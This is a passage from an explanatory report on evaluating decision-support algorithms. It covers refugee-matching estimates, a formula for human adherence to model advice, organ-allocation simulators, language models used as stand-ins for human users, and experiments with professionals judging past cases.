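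With enough data, the error in this example would shrink to zero. Bastani and colleagues argue that the danger is greatest with "medium data", where there are enough records to train a model that passes the usual checks but too few for a precise IPW estimate. They include refugee matching in this category. Matches are scarce because there are so many possible placements. In the employment service's replay, which had two options, 560 of 1,000 people matched. Given how many refugees went to each location in the 2018 American test, we would expect only about 42 of the 919 to have gone by chance to the location the algorithm chose.

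### The developers' reply

Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to the developers before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues re-estimated the American gains with IPW and AIPW in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026). They used the original models and placements but pooled four quarters of arrivals. They then repeated the analysis on everyone the agency placed in 2016, using a different type of model.

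In some versions, they also merged all locations that had received less than 1% of refugees. The algorithm could recommend this group but not a particular location within it, so a lottery would pick the location. Merging avoids extreme weights, such as 200 for a refugee in a location that received 0.5% of placements. In the last two rows of the table, the algorithm places families one at a time as they arrive, as an agency would have to, instead of all at once.

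| Gains in percentage points (95% interval) | Model-based | AIPW | IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| Original data, small locations merged | 12.5 | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| Newer data | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Newer data, small locations merged | 7.8 | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |
| Newer data, one at a time | 6.8 | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) |
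| Newer data, one at a time, small locations merged | 6.5 | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) |

These gains are relative to actual employment of 33.7% in the original data and 34.2% in the newer data.

If the original gain had been entirely false, as in the simulation, the IPW estimate should have been near zero. It was 14.2 points, and merging the small locations moved both intervals above zero. The developers also tried estimating the placement probabilities from refugees' traits, and using a variant of AIPW that includes each location's match rate. Every estimate in the paper is positive and most are statistically significant, which is fairly good evidence that the algorithm's placements would have produced some gain.

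The size of the gain is much less certain. On the original data, the model-based gain was 13.2 points, but the AIPW estimate is consistent with a true gain anywhere from −4.5 to 23.6. On the newer data, the IPW estimate was about half the model-based figure, or a fifth of it with small locations merged. Across all the set-ups, the IPW estimates run from 1.6 to 20.7 points. The positive results are not separate confirmations, because they reuse largely the same refugees. The evidence suggests that the winner's curse probably doesn't account for all of the gain, which is a weaker conclusion than the developers' claim that it did not drive their original results.

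Their explanation for avoiding it also involves regularisation. Their models shrink differences between locations, so the models may have found enough real synergies between people and places to make good matches while underestimating the size of those synergies. In the two-city example, regularisation produced a false synergy. Either can happen, depending on the model and the data, so a simulation can't show which happened with the real refugees.

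IPW and AIPW also can't remove confounding. Based on their own checks and conversations with the agency, the developers say past placements of these refugees were unrelated to their expected outcomes. Strasser Ceballos and Kern (2025), in *Location matching on shaky grounds*, are less confident. They note that the agency considers mental health needs when it places people, and that these needs can affect someone's chance of finding work but aren't in GeoMatch's data. This is less of a worry in Switzerland, where placement is nearly random.

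### The replay against the Swiss trial

All of these American estimates assume that placement officers follow every recommendation. The Swiss trial produced the first published estimate to include officers' changes to the recommendations.

The Swiss migration office hoped for a significant increase in employment within two to three years, Swissinfo reported. The algorithm's half of the cases and the comparison half had identical quotas for each canton and for the main nationalities, so the algorithm could raise employment only by changing who went where, not by sending more people to the places with the most jobs.

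Officers accepted 96.5% of the algorithm's recommendations and 97.3% of the ordinary ones. Many of their overrides concerned family ties or medical needs. The Swiss replay's assumption that everyone complies therefore introduced little error, though it would have been badly wrong for the caseworkers of 2005.

The trial's main result was the gain of 2.2 points in the share of months employed over three years. The closest match for the 2018 projection is employment in the 36th month:

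| | 2018 replay | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 888 arrivals in 2013 | 2,156 adults placed in 2020–23 |
| In work in the third year, usual placement | 15% | 44.8% |
| In work in the third year, algorithm | 26% | 49.4% |
| Gain | 11 points | 4.6 points (0.8 to 8.5) |

Bansak and colleagues describe this as roughly half of the projected gain. They list several reasons for the shortfall. The replay had no nationality quotas, so it could send people to cantons where others from their country already lived. It placed a whole year's arrivals at once, while the real system had to place each case without knowing who would come next. The deployed model also had data on fewer traits. These reasons are plausible, but the winner's curse would also have produced a shortfall, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

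A better test is to compare the trial's results with what the deployed model predicted for the placements that officers made. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, it predicted a gain of 3.0 points in the share of months employed, and the actual gain was 3.9 (1.1 to 6.7), so there is no sign that the prediction was inflated. For those placed in 2020 and 2021, the model also predicted a gain, but the actual gain was roughly zero. Its training data came from before the pandemic, which closed many of the hotels and restaurants where refugees often find their first jobs. A replay on records from before 2020 couldn't have shown the effect of those closures. The researchers had not planned to compare the two periods, and the evidence that the effects differed is moderate (p = 0.039 with statistical adjustments and 0.070 without).

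The two groups' employment rates were almost the same throughout the first year and separated later, so anyone judging the algorithm by first-year jobs would have concluded that it had no effect. The jobs also seem to have been fairly stable, since the algorithm raised the share of cases in which an adult held one job for at least six months by 5.6 percentage points, from 40.2%.

Bansak and colleagues estimate that the tool costs 50 Swiss francs per adult to run and saves the government about 1,300 after costs. The saving is uncertain because it relies on an estimated gain of 1.95 points per individual, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.10 to 4.01).

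There is no comparable evidence for the United States. The developers' work with American agencies stopped in 2020, when the pandemic cut refugee admissions, and resumed in 2022, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Strasser Ceballos and Kern reported in 2025 that the American pilot had no published results.

### What counts as integration

Even a replay free of all these errors measures success only on the chosen outcome. Strasser Ceballos and Kern tried GeoMatch's method on German survey data with two targets, employment and social integration. They measured social integration by how often refugees took part in social activities, including contact with locals.

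When the algorithm maximised employment, the employment rate rose by 98% compared with random placement, but social integration rose by only 14%. When it maximised social integration instead, social integration rose by 56%. The exact sizes of these gains deserve the same caution as the 2018 projections, but the gap between 14% and 56% suggests that the cities where refugees are most likely to find work are often not the ones where they would integrate best socially.

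Even with employment as the goal, there are choices to make about families. Suppose a couple could go to either of two cities:

| | First adult's chance | Second adult's chance | At least one in work | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 70% | 10% | 73% | 40% |
| City B | 45% | 45% | 70% | 45% |

The 2018 paper's rule maximises the probability that at least one person works, which favours city A. For its trial, the Swiss migration office asked for the average of the adults' chances of working, which favours city B. Neither rule is a statistical mistake. A family that needs one steady income might prefer A, and an office that wants both partners to have jobs would prefer B.

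Strasser Ceballos and Kern recommend that agencies consider an index that combines several kinds of integration. GeoMatch could target other outcomes if the data were available, according to the Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch* page. Those data are often unavailable. At the time of the 2018 replay, for example, American agencies did not track even employment beyond the first 90 days.

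## Adding human decisions to the simulation

The 3.2-point gain in the employment service's replay is based on the assumption that advisers follow every recommendation. To estimate the joint policy value, developers need a second model that predicts how decision-makers will respond to the first model's recommendations.

### The adherence formula

The expected gain from giving people a model is a sum over the cases where the person and the model disagree:

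gain = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (p × b)

N is the total number of cases. For each disagreement, p is the chance that the decision-maker adopts the recommendation, and b is the expected outcome of the model's choice minus that of the person's own choice.

In the 1,000-case replay, we treat each person's actual assignment as the adviser's first choice and assume the estimated benefits are right. The model and the advisers disagree about 440 people. Advisers would send 120 whom the model advises against sending, but 40% of that group find work with or without the course, so b is zero. The model recommends sending the other 320, but the advisers would not. The course would raise this group's average chance of a job from 45% to 55%.

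The formula gives 3.2 points (320 × 10 ÷ 1,000) if advisers adopt every recommendation, as in the replay, and 0.96 points if they adopt a random 30% (96 of the 320).

Advisers don't choose at random, though. Suppose half of the 320 would gain 15 points from the course and the other half 5, so the average is still 10.

| Which 96 people the advisers agree to send | Extra jobs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
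| A random 96 of the 320 | 9.6 | 0.96 points |
| 96 of those who would gain 15 points | 14.4 | 1.44 points |
| 96 of those who would gain 5 points | 4.8 | 0.48 points |

Adherence is 30% in every row, but the best result is three times the worst. Adherence of 30% could also do harm. Suppose 240 of the 320 would gain 15 points and the other 80 would lose 5, perhaps because the course would interrupt a promising job search, so the average gain is again 10. If the 96 include all 80 of those people, the result is a loss of 0.16 points. But if advisers override the model for exactly those 80 and follow it for the other 240, the gain is 3.6 points, more than the model would achieve by itself.

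The formula can be rewritten to separate how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it:

gain = d × (average p × average b + covariance of p and b)

Here d is the share of cases in the disagreement group, which is 0.32 for the 320 people. The covariance is positive if people adopt the advice more often where it helps more. Its values in the table are 0, +1.5 and −1.5, in that order, so the second row is 0.32 × (0.3 × 10 + 1.5) = 1.44.

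Developers can raise the average p without improving the covariance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which 75% of the AI's advice was correct.

Changes to the interface altered how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from flawed advice. An interface that only makes people follow advice more often raises the gain if the model is usually better than the person, and lowers it if not.

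The formula makes two weak assumptions. It assumes that seeing recommendations doesn't affect the cases where the person and the model already agree. It also multiplies p and b for people with the same record, which assumes that adoption doesn't depend on anything missing from the record. The second assumption fails if an adviser overrides the model because a jobseeker has an unrecorded interview on Thursday, in this case to the jobseeker's advantage.

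Sending 96 more people to the course takes 96 more places. If the course is full, advisers also have to adopt 96 of the 120 recommendations not to send someone. Nobody misses out on a job because of the swap in this example, so the gain is still 0.96 points, but it depends on advisers being willing to turn people away.

### Running the simulation

For a single average, the formula is enough. Developers need a simulation when one decision affects the next, for example because places run out or advisers lose patience with the tool. It works through the past cases in date order:

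1. Take the adviser's own choice and the model's recommendation. If they agree, keep the recorded outcome.
2. If they disagree, calculate p from the model of human response and draw a random number between 0 and 1. The simulated adviser adopts the recommendation if the number is below p.
3. If she adopts it, use the estimated outcome of the model's choice. If not, keep the recorded outcome.
4. Update whatever has changed, such as the number of places left, and go to the next case.
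5. Repeat the whole run many times and look at the spread.

The spread across runs understates the uncertainty in the gain. With 30% random adherence, the number of adopted recommendations varies by about 8 either way between runs, which moves the gain by only 0.08 points. But the replay's 95% interval for the full gain was −0.9 to 7.3 points, which becomes −0.3 to 2.2 at 30% adherence, and running the simulation ten thousand times does not narrow it.

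### Four ways to model the response

| Model of the response | How the simulation sets p | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | The same for everyone | An adherence rate from a pilot or a similar tool |
| Confidence rule | High when the person is unsure | Confidence ratings made before the person sees the advice |
| Fitted to past behaviour | Predicted from the details of the case | Many past recommendations, with each person's response |
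| Changing trust | Rises or falls with experience of the model | The same people's decisions over time, with the feedback they received |

A fixed rate is the easiest to use and to argue about. Its weakness, shown in the first table, is that it treats adoption as random. Developers without a good estimate can work backwards from the gain they need. If the model must bring at least 5 extra jobs per 1,000 people to be worth its cost, random adherence has to reach about 16%. The required rate falls to 10% if advisers adopt the advice only for people who would gain 15 points, and rises to 31% if they adopt it only for those who would gain 5.

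The acceptance rate needs careful measurement because people's initial leanings are often unrecorded. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes two solutions. Experimenters can record each person's decision before showing the advice, then count how often people switch. Or they can compare people who saw the advice with a control group who didn't. Suppose 70% of the control group disagree with the model about a case, but only 49% of those who saw its advice do. The acceptance rate is then (70 − 49) ÷ 70 = 30%.

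The confidence rule reflects how people say they use advice. In its simplest form, the rule is that people follow the model whenever their confidence is below some threshold. If advisers are unsure about 160 of the 320 cases, they adopt the model's recommendation in those 160. The gain is then 1.6 points if the people affected would benefit by the average amount, 2.4 if they are the ones who would gain 15 points, and 0.8 if they are the ones who would gain 5. So the developers need to know whether advisers are unsure in the cases where the recommendation would help most.

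A sharp confidence threshold for switching to the AI's answer is probably too simple. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Higher confidence on a five-point scale was associated with lower odds of switching (odds ratio 0.58). If that ratio applies to each point on the scale, someone who would switch half the time at a confidence of 3 would switch 37% of the time at 4 and 25% at 5. The study had only 27 participants, so the ratio is a rough guide.

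A model fitted to past behaviour can account for factors besides confidence, such as an adviser's caseload or the jobseeker's age. The usual choice is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the case's features into a probability. However, a service launching its first model has no past responses to fit. It could use responses to an older tool, but advisers may treat the new one differently.

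People's trust in a model changes as they see it make mistakes, and they may count a sound recommendation as a mistake if it turns out badly. Among jobseekers whom the model rightly recommends for the course, 45% still don't find work. Suppose an adviser starts by adopting half of the recommendations she disagrees with, and cuts that rate by a fifth each time someone she sent on the model's advice is out of work a year later. If successes do nothing to restore her trust, her adherence averages about 19% after she has sent ten jobseekers on the model's advice, even if every recommendation was sound. Fitting a rule like this takes repeated decisions with feedback, as in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

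Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, use a version that doesn't wait for outcomes. They assume that people ignore the model when they are confident, but remember how often it contradicted them. When they are unsure, they follow it with probability

r = 1 − (share of confident cases in which the model disagrees with the person)

Suppose advisers are confident about 600 of the 1,000 cases and unsure about 400, and the model contradicts them in 240 of the confident ones. Then r = 1 − 240 ÷ 600 = 60%. If 160 of the 320 people are among the unsure cases, advisers adopt 96 recommendations, which gives the 30% adherence in the first table.

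This model of trust can reverse the choice between two versions of a tool. Suppose version B is the same as version A, except that it contradicts confident advisers in only 30 cases, and in 20 of those it would send the person on the course.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if advisers followed everything | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Chance that an unsure advisor follows it | 60% | 95% |
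| Recommendations to send that advisers adopt | 96 | 152 |
| Gain with advisers deciding | 0.96 points | 1.52 points |

A replay alone would favor version A. Amin and colleagues propose switching between two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and another to help where they are not. The benefit of this design depends on the assumption that confident advisers never listen to a model that disagrees with them. If they sometimes would, the design misses chances to correct them when they are wrong.

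How people are expected to respond to advice can change which advice is best, as well as which model to choose. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) studies sequences of decisions in which people follow only some recommendations. As an invented example, suppose a preparatory course raises someone's chance of a job by 20 percentage points if the adviser then arranges a work placement, but lowers it by 5 points otherwise. Job-search coaching adds 6 points without any follow-up. A model designed for full adherence recommends the course. If advisers arrange the placement only 30% of the time, the course adds an average of 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5 points, so coaching is the better recommendation.

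### Surgeons and donor livers

Organ allocation has the longest record of simulating human decisions because it has data that most services lack. When a donor organ becomes available in the United States, the allocation policy ranks the patients who could receive it. Transplant centres receive offers in that order, and each can accept or decline for its patient. The offers and responses go into national records, so researchers can fit a model of acceptance to hundreds of thousands of real decisions.

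The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses transplant data for the US government, built the Liver Simulated Allocation Model (LSAM) to replay past donors and patients under a proposed policy. For each offer, LSAM calculates the probability of acceptance and draws a random number to determine whether the simulated surgeon accepts. If the surgeon declines, the model moves on to the next patient.

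A policy called Share 35 provided a test. From June 2013, it gave the sickest patients, those scoring 35 or more on a scale of liver disease called MELD, better access to livers from elsewhere in their region. *Liver Simulated Allocation Modeling* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2018) compared LSAM's projections for a year before and a year after the change with what happened. The simulator correctly predicted more transplants, fewer discarded livers, fewer deaths on the waiting list and more sharing between areas, but it overestimated the increase in sharing and the number of deaths, and underestimated the number of transplants. Getting the directions right was probably enough for a policymaker deciding whether to adopt the rule, but it wasn't enough for one planning how many livers would need transport.

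Surgeons also changed their behaviour. *Share 35 changes in center-level liver acceptance practices* (2017) examined offers to patients near the top of the list from 2011 to 2015. For patients with scores of 35 or more, the odds of acceptance fell after the policy, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.64. Because an odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, the fall in the acceptance rate depends on the starting rate. If surgeons had accepted 50% of such offers before, they would have accepted 39% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth. If they had accepted 10%, they would have accepted 6.6% afterwards, a fall of about a third.

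The declined livers were of about the same quality before and after, so worse offers don't seem to explain the change. Acceptance fell in every region, but by less in the two that already had regional sharing, which suggests that the policy caused much of the fall. Something else may have contributed, since acceptance fell in those two regions too.

A likely reason LSAM overestimated sharing is that a surgeon who expects another offer soon can wait for a better one. Akshat, Gentry and Raghavan (2024), in *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation*, point out that LSAM's acceptance model ignores how many organs are available. They also note that the model was trained on data from a time when livers travelled less, so distance counts heavily against an offer. This flaw would make LSAM predict too little sharing. Neither flaw explains why LSAM predicted too few transplants,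 since a liver that one surgeon declines can go to the next patient.

An employment service could have the same problem. If advisers used to receive five recommendations a week and the new model sends fifty, their old acceptance rate is a poor guide to how often they will accept the new recommendations.

### Good on average, poor for children

A response model can fit most decisions and still fail for a small group. *Liver Simulated Allocation Model Does Not Accurately Predict Organ Offer Decisions* (Wood, Mogul and colleagues, 2021) tested LSAM's acceptance model on about 930,000 offers from 2013 to 2016, only 4% of which were for children. Outside the most urgent category, the AUC was 0.81 for children and about 0.9 for adults. For children under two it was 0.78, and for the most urgent cases in that age group it was 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

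Surgeons may weigh a liver's size or a child's growth in ways that the model, fitted mostly to adults, doesn't capture. As a result, LSAM is least reliable for predicting whether a new policy would help young children. Developers of other tools can run the same check by comparing predicted and actual responses separately for each group that a policy might affect, and for each kind of decision-maker.

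### Does adding decisions make a simulation more realistic?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), an Australian team, built *simKAP*, a kidney allocation simulator that can run with or without clinical decisions. Australia first offers kidneys nationally to patients with very high priority scores, then within the donor's state. About 25% of kidneys actually go through the national scheme and 75% through the states. When the simulation applied the rules and assumed every offer was accepted, 45% went through the national scheme and 55% through the states.

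The team then added a decision step in which the chance of accepting a kidney depends on its tissue mismatch with the patient and the patient's sensitivity, meaning how readily their immune system rejects donors. For a patient with a sensitivity score of 20 out of 100 and a mismatch score of 5, the chance of acceptance is (1 − 20 ÷ 100) × (1 − 5 ÷ 50) = 72%. The team also let patients join and leave the waiting list during the simulation. With both additions, a summary measure of the difference between simulated and real allocations fell from 0.3 to 0.15.

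The full version was closest to reality in 20 of 21 patient categories, and the exception was again children. The result supports modelling decisions, but part of the improvement comes from the changing waiting list. The researchers also based the acceptance formula on their own judgment about what matters rather than fitting a model to recorded refusals, so the match with reality doesn't show that the formula describes how clinicians think.

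A close match can also be weak evidence if the simulation's inputs were set from the data it is compared with. In *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany*, Kakavand, Coemans and colleagues (2026) set the number of donated kidneys from the number transplanted. The simulated number of transplants was therefore bound to be close to the 19,517 in the German registry, and it matched exactly. A harder test is how long patients waited from starting dialysis to transplant. The median was 6.95 years in the simulation and 5.81 in the registry.

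The researchers then simulated abolishing a separate programme that gives older donors' kidneys to older patients. Nobody knew how surgeons would respond to those kidneys under the general programme, so the simulation reused the acceptance odds from that programme. The assumption may be reasonable, but it concerns behaviour that the policy would change.

In *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent account of fitting such a simulator. They started with the transplant registry's logistic model of offer acceptance, then tuned six parameters until the simulation matched national data for 2017 to 2019. Five are in the acceptance model, including the weight on how many times a lung has already been declined, and the sixth is the number of offers after which a lung becomes unusable.

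The tuned simulator produced an average of 7,345 transplants, against 7,352 in reality. This agreement was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had tuned the simulator to match the number of unused lungs, and every donated lung is either transplanted or unused. They also ran it on 2016, when an older geographic rule applied. As in reality, a smaller share of patients received transplants and a larger share were still waiting than in the later period, but 768 simulated patients left the list without a transplant, compared with 543 in reality. Shin and colleagues treat 2016 as a check on robustness, because the simulator wasn't built for that year's rules. They also warn that past acceptance may not reflect what clinicians and patients decide in the future.

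### Fixed behaviour or guessed behaviour

Developers who know that behaviour will change can either hold it fixed, which Share 35 showed to be wrong, or guess how it will change, which may be worse.

Researchers at the US transplant registry argue for holding it fixed in most cases. Wood, Weaver and colleagues (2024), in *Principles for simulating the organ allocation system*, say that the registry changes only the allocation policy between simulations. Changing several things at once makes the results harder to interpret, and nobody can reliably predict new technology or new habits. The results are therefore answers to the question of what would have happened in the past under another policy, and not forecasts. They recommend five steps:

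1. Define the specific question and how the results will answer it.
2. Design the parts of the simulator, including the acceptance model, for that question.
3. Check each part, and then the whole, against a recent period.
4. Use those checks to set limits on how far to trust the results.
5. Depart from the observed system as little as possible.

They criticise a study by Blandon and colleagues that adjusted LSAM's acceptance model by hand to reflect expected changes in behaviour, without justifying the size of the adjustments. They propose fitting a new acceptance model to recent decisions instead, and comparing any assumed shift with the shifts that followed earlier policy changes.

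A developer can report the result with behaviour held fixed, then rerun the simulation with a behaviour change as large as one that has happened before, such as multiplying the odds of acceptance by 0.64. In the employment example, this would lower adherence from 30% to 22% and the gain with random adoption from 0.96 points to 0.69. If the developer would proceed under either result, the exact size of the behaviour change matters less.

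### Language models as stand-ins for people

When there are no past human responses to fit a model to, some developers ask a language model to play the person using the tool. Simulated users are cheap and available in any number, and they can repeat a task with every version of the tool. Evidence so far suggests that they use advice better than real people do and accept it too readily.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) directly compares human participants with simulated ones. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what care the patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots or to a control group whose members could use whatever they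 normally would, such as a search engine. They then replaced the participants with a language model told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots answering alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and did worse at identifying conditions. The simulation would have predicted a much more useful product.

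The simulated users' results also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. Their average scores for choosing the level of care were only weakly related to real people's scores, and their scores for identifying conditions were unrelated. In 26 of 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, the simulated users chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas real people's choices varied.

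In the transcripts, chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations with real people, but far fewer people put one in their answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people went on to list, 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions, and the covariance in the adherence formula was close to zero. People also left out symptoms, which made the advice worse than it would have been with the full scenario.

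Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 with models that are now old, and used one model, GPT-4o, for every simulated patient. Later studies give little reason to assume that better models would imitate people more closely. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent. On an index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of humans scored 92.7 against another. Simulators were more cooperative than people, gave all the necessary information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent seemed more successful than it was with real customers. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people.

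The choice of simulator can affect a tool's test results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the same customer-service agent with different models playing the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. Compared with people in the United States, simulated customers made moderately difficult tasks look too easy and the hardest ones look too hard. The average gap between simulated and real customers across levels of difficulty was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An employment service that relied on such a simulator could misjudge how well its tool works, especially for groups the simulator imitates poorly.

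These studies used participants with assigned goals, who had no reason to give up. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), Liang Chen used 2,790 real sales conversations at a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model the conversation so far, asked it for the customer's next message and compared that with the real one. For customers who eventually paid, the simulated messages showed about the right level of interest. For those who didn't, 13.5% of simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of real ones, and 40.1% showed that the customer was considering the purchase, compared with 21.9% of real ones.

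Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient cut the average error to a fifth of its previous size but hardly changed the gap between the two groups. The simulated customers became more reluctant to buy, but the added reluctance was in simulations of people who had actually bought. A model of adherence could likewise match the overall rate at which advisers follow recommendations but be wrong about which ones they follow, and the first table shows how much that can change the result.

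Simulated users might still be useful for ranking designs if they respond to changes as people do. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested this with an earlier experiment in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Their best open model was off by an average of 22.5 points on how often people relied on the answer, and by 8.3 points on differences between subjects such as mathematics and law. Repeating the experiment with new people would give an expected error of about 3.5 points. The simulation was also less accurate on these differences than assuming there were none, which gave an error of 4.6 points. However, the models were small or old by current standards, and the comparison rests on one experiment.

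Simulated people seem more useful for finding out what might go wrong than for measuring how often it will. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) simulated public reactions to 50 real changes in products and policies. AI judges found that the simulated reactions included 67–90% of the concerns people had actually raised. But when the full system used its simulation to recommend one of five actions, such as releasing or delaying the change, its recommendations matched what really happened no more often than chance.

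Most of the people in these comparisons were patients or customers, not professionals who use the same tool every day. Simulated advisers could help the employment service spot a confusing screen or an objection it hadn't considered. But the service needs to observe real advisers to measure the adherence rate in its formula and to learn which recommendations they adopt.

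## Testing with decision-makers on past cases

The employment service can measure how advisers respond to the model by asking some of them to judge old files. Each adviser reads the records of people who registered in 2025, as the records stood on the day of the decision, and says whether she would send each person on the course. For some files, the screen also shows the model's recommendation. Her answers don't affect any jobseeker, and the service gets the results within weeks.

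To score the answers, the service needs to know which decision was right. This is harder for the course than for a question such as whether an X-ray shows a broken bone, because each file contains the outcome of only one decision, whereas the bone is broken or not regardless of what the doctor decides. The service can score a decision by the average benefit that a replay estimates for similar people, or it can ask experts. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used expert ratings to test a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Five specialists rated every possible treatment for each case before the experiment began. Such scores measure agreement with experts, so a model loses marks if it is right and the experts are wrong.

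### Designing the experiment

The best participants are the people who will use the model. Researchers often recruit laypeople instead because experts are hard to find in large numbers, as Kornowicz (2024) notes in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that about a third of studies used a simulated AI. Results from such studies may not carry over to professionals. According to research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experienced radiologists more often ignore correct advice, while wrong advice misleads novices more easily. The service should therefore include both new and experienced advisers. It should pick them at random, because volunteers are probably the ones who like the model.

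Evaluators also have to decide whether an adviser sees the same file twice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used three designs in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologist saw an algorithm's predictions and whether she saw the patient's clinical history, which made four conditions.

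| Design | Radiologists | What each one did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each case once | 159 | Read 60 cases, 15 under each condition, with the conditions in random order | Never shows the same person judging the same case with and without AI |
| Each case four times | 33 | Read 60 cases under every condition, with at least two weeks between repeats | Readers may remember a case |
| Without AI, then with it | 35 | Read 50 cases without AI, then again with it | Mixes the effect of the AI with that of a second look |

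Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing a group using AI with a group working without it would have taken a very large sample. Comparing each radiologist's work with and without AI needs fewer participants, but they may remember the cases. The two-week gap, called a washout period, is meant to let them forget. Agarwal and colleagues checked that it had worked, and found that radiologists' estimates moved towards the algorithm's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The order of the conditions made no difference to accuracy, though radiologists got faster as they became used to the software.

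Recording advisers' first opinions measures adherence directly, but advisers who have just committed to an answer may defend it, or may improve it simply by thinking again. The service can measure the effect of thinking again by having advisers review some files twice without seeing the model's recommendation. If advisers at work will see the recommendation as soon as they open a file, the service should also test that arrangement.

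The mix of easy and hard cases can reverse the result. Sivaraman and colleagues first tested their model on the records of 6,928 past patients, and it scored better than the doctors' decisions. For patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, the doctors scored better, though not significantly, and the model's advantage was significantly smaller than for other patients. They therefore used only complex cases in their experiment. To get results for all patients, an experimenter can include extra hard cases and then reweight the results. If hard cases are 10% of real work but half of the test, each hard case should count as 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 of a case, and each easy one as 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 cases.

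Including extra model errors is riskier, because people notice them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. The participants were laypeople and the sums were small, but the result suggests that adding many errors to a test would also make advisers less likely to adopt good advice. Keeping the real error rate and recruiting more advisers is safer, though it costs more.

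### Adherence to right and wrong advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each and recorded their first answers. They then showed the physicians the answers and cited sources of an AI system called CORA and let them change their minds. In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

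| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician changed answer | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 110 ÷ 171 = 64% |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 17 | 17 ÷ 48 = 35% |

The physicians gained 110 right answers and lost 17, which should have raised their accuracy by 12.6 percentage points (93 ÷ 736). It rose by only 11.8 points, from 70.8% to 82.6%, because in six decisions physicians also abandoned a right answer that CORA agreed with. The adherence formula assumes this never happens.

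A single adherence rate would lose much of this information. The physicians changed their answers in 127 of the 219 decisions, or 58%. If they had been equally likely to change their answers whether the advice was right or wrong, the gain would have been 0.58 × (171 − 48) ÷ 736 = 9.7 points. They did better because they were more likely to accept advice when it was right.

The employment service can't sort single files into right and wrong advice, but it can sort them by estimated benefit. In one of the earlier examples, the model and the advisers disagreed about 320 people, of whom 240 would gain 15 points from the course and 80 would lose 5. Suppose the service tests its advisers on equal numbers of each kind, and they adopt 40% of the good recommendations and 20% of the bad ones. In the simulation, p is then 0.4 for the first group and 0.2 for the second:

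gain = (240 × 0.4 × 0.15 − 80 × 0.2 × 0.05) ÷ 1,000 = 1.36 percentage points

Applying the test's average rate of 30% to everyone would give only 0.96 points. That average is too low because half of the test recommendations were bad, compared with a quarter of the real ones.

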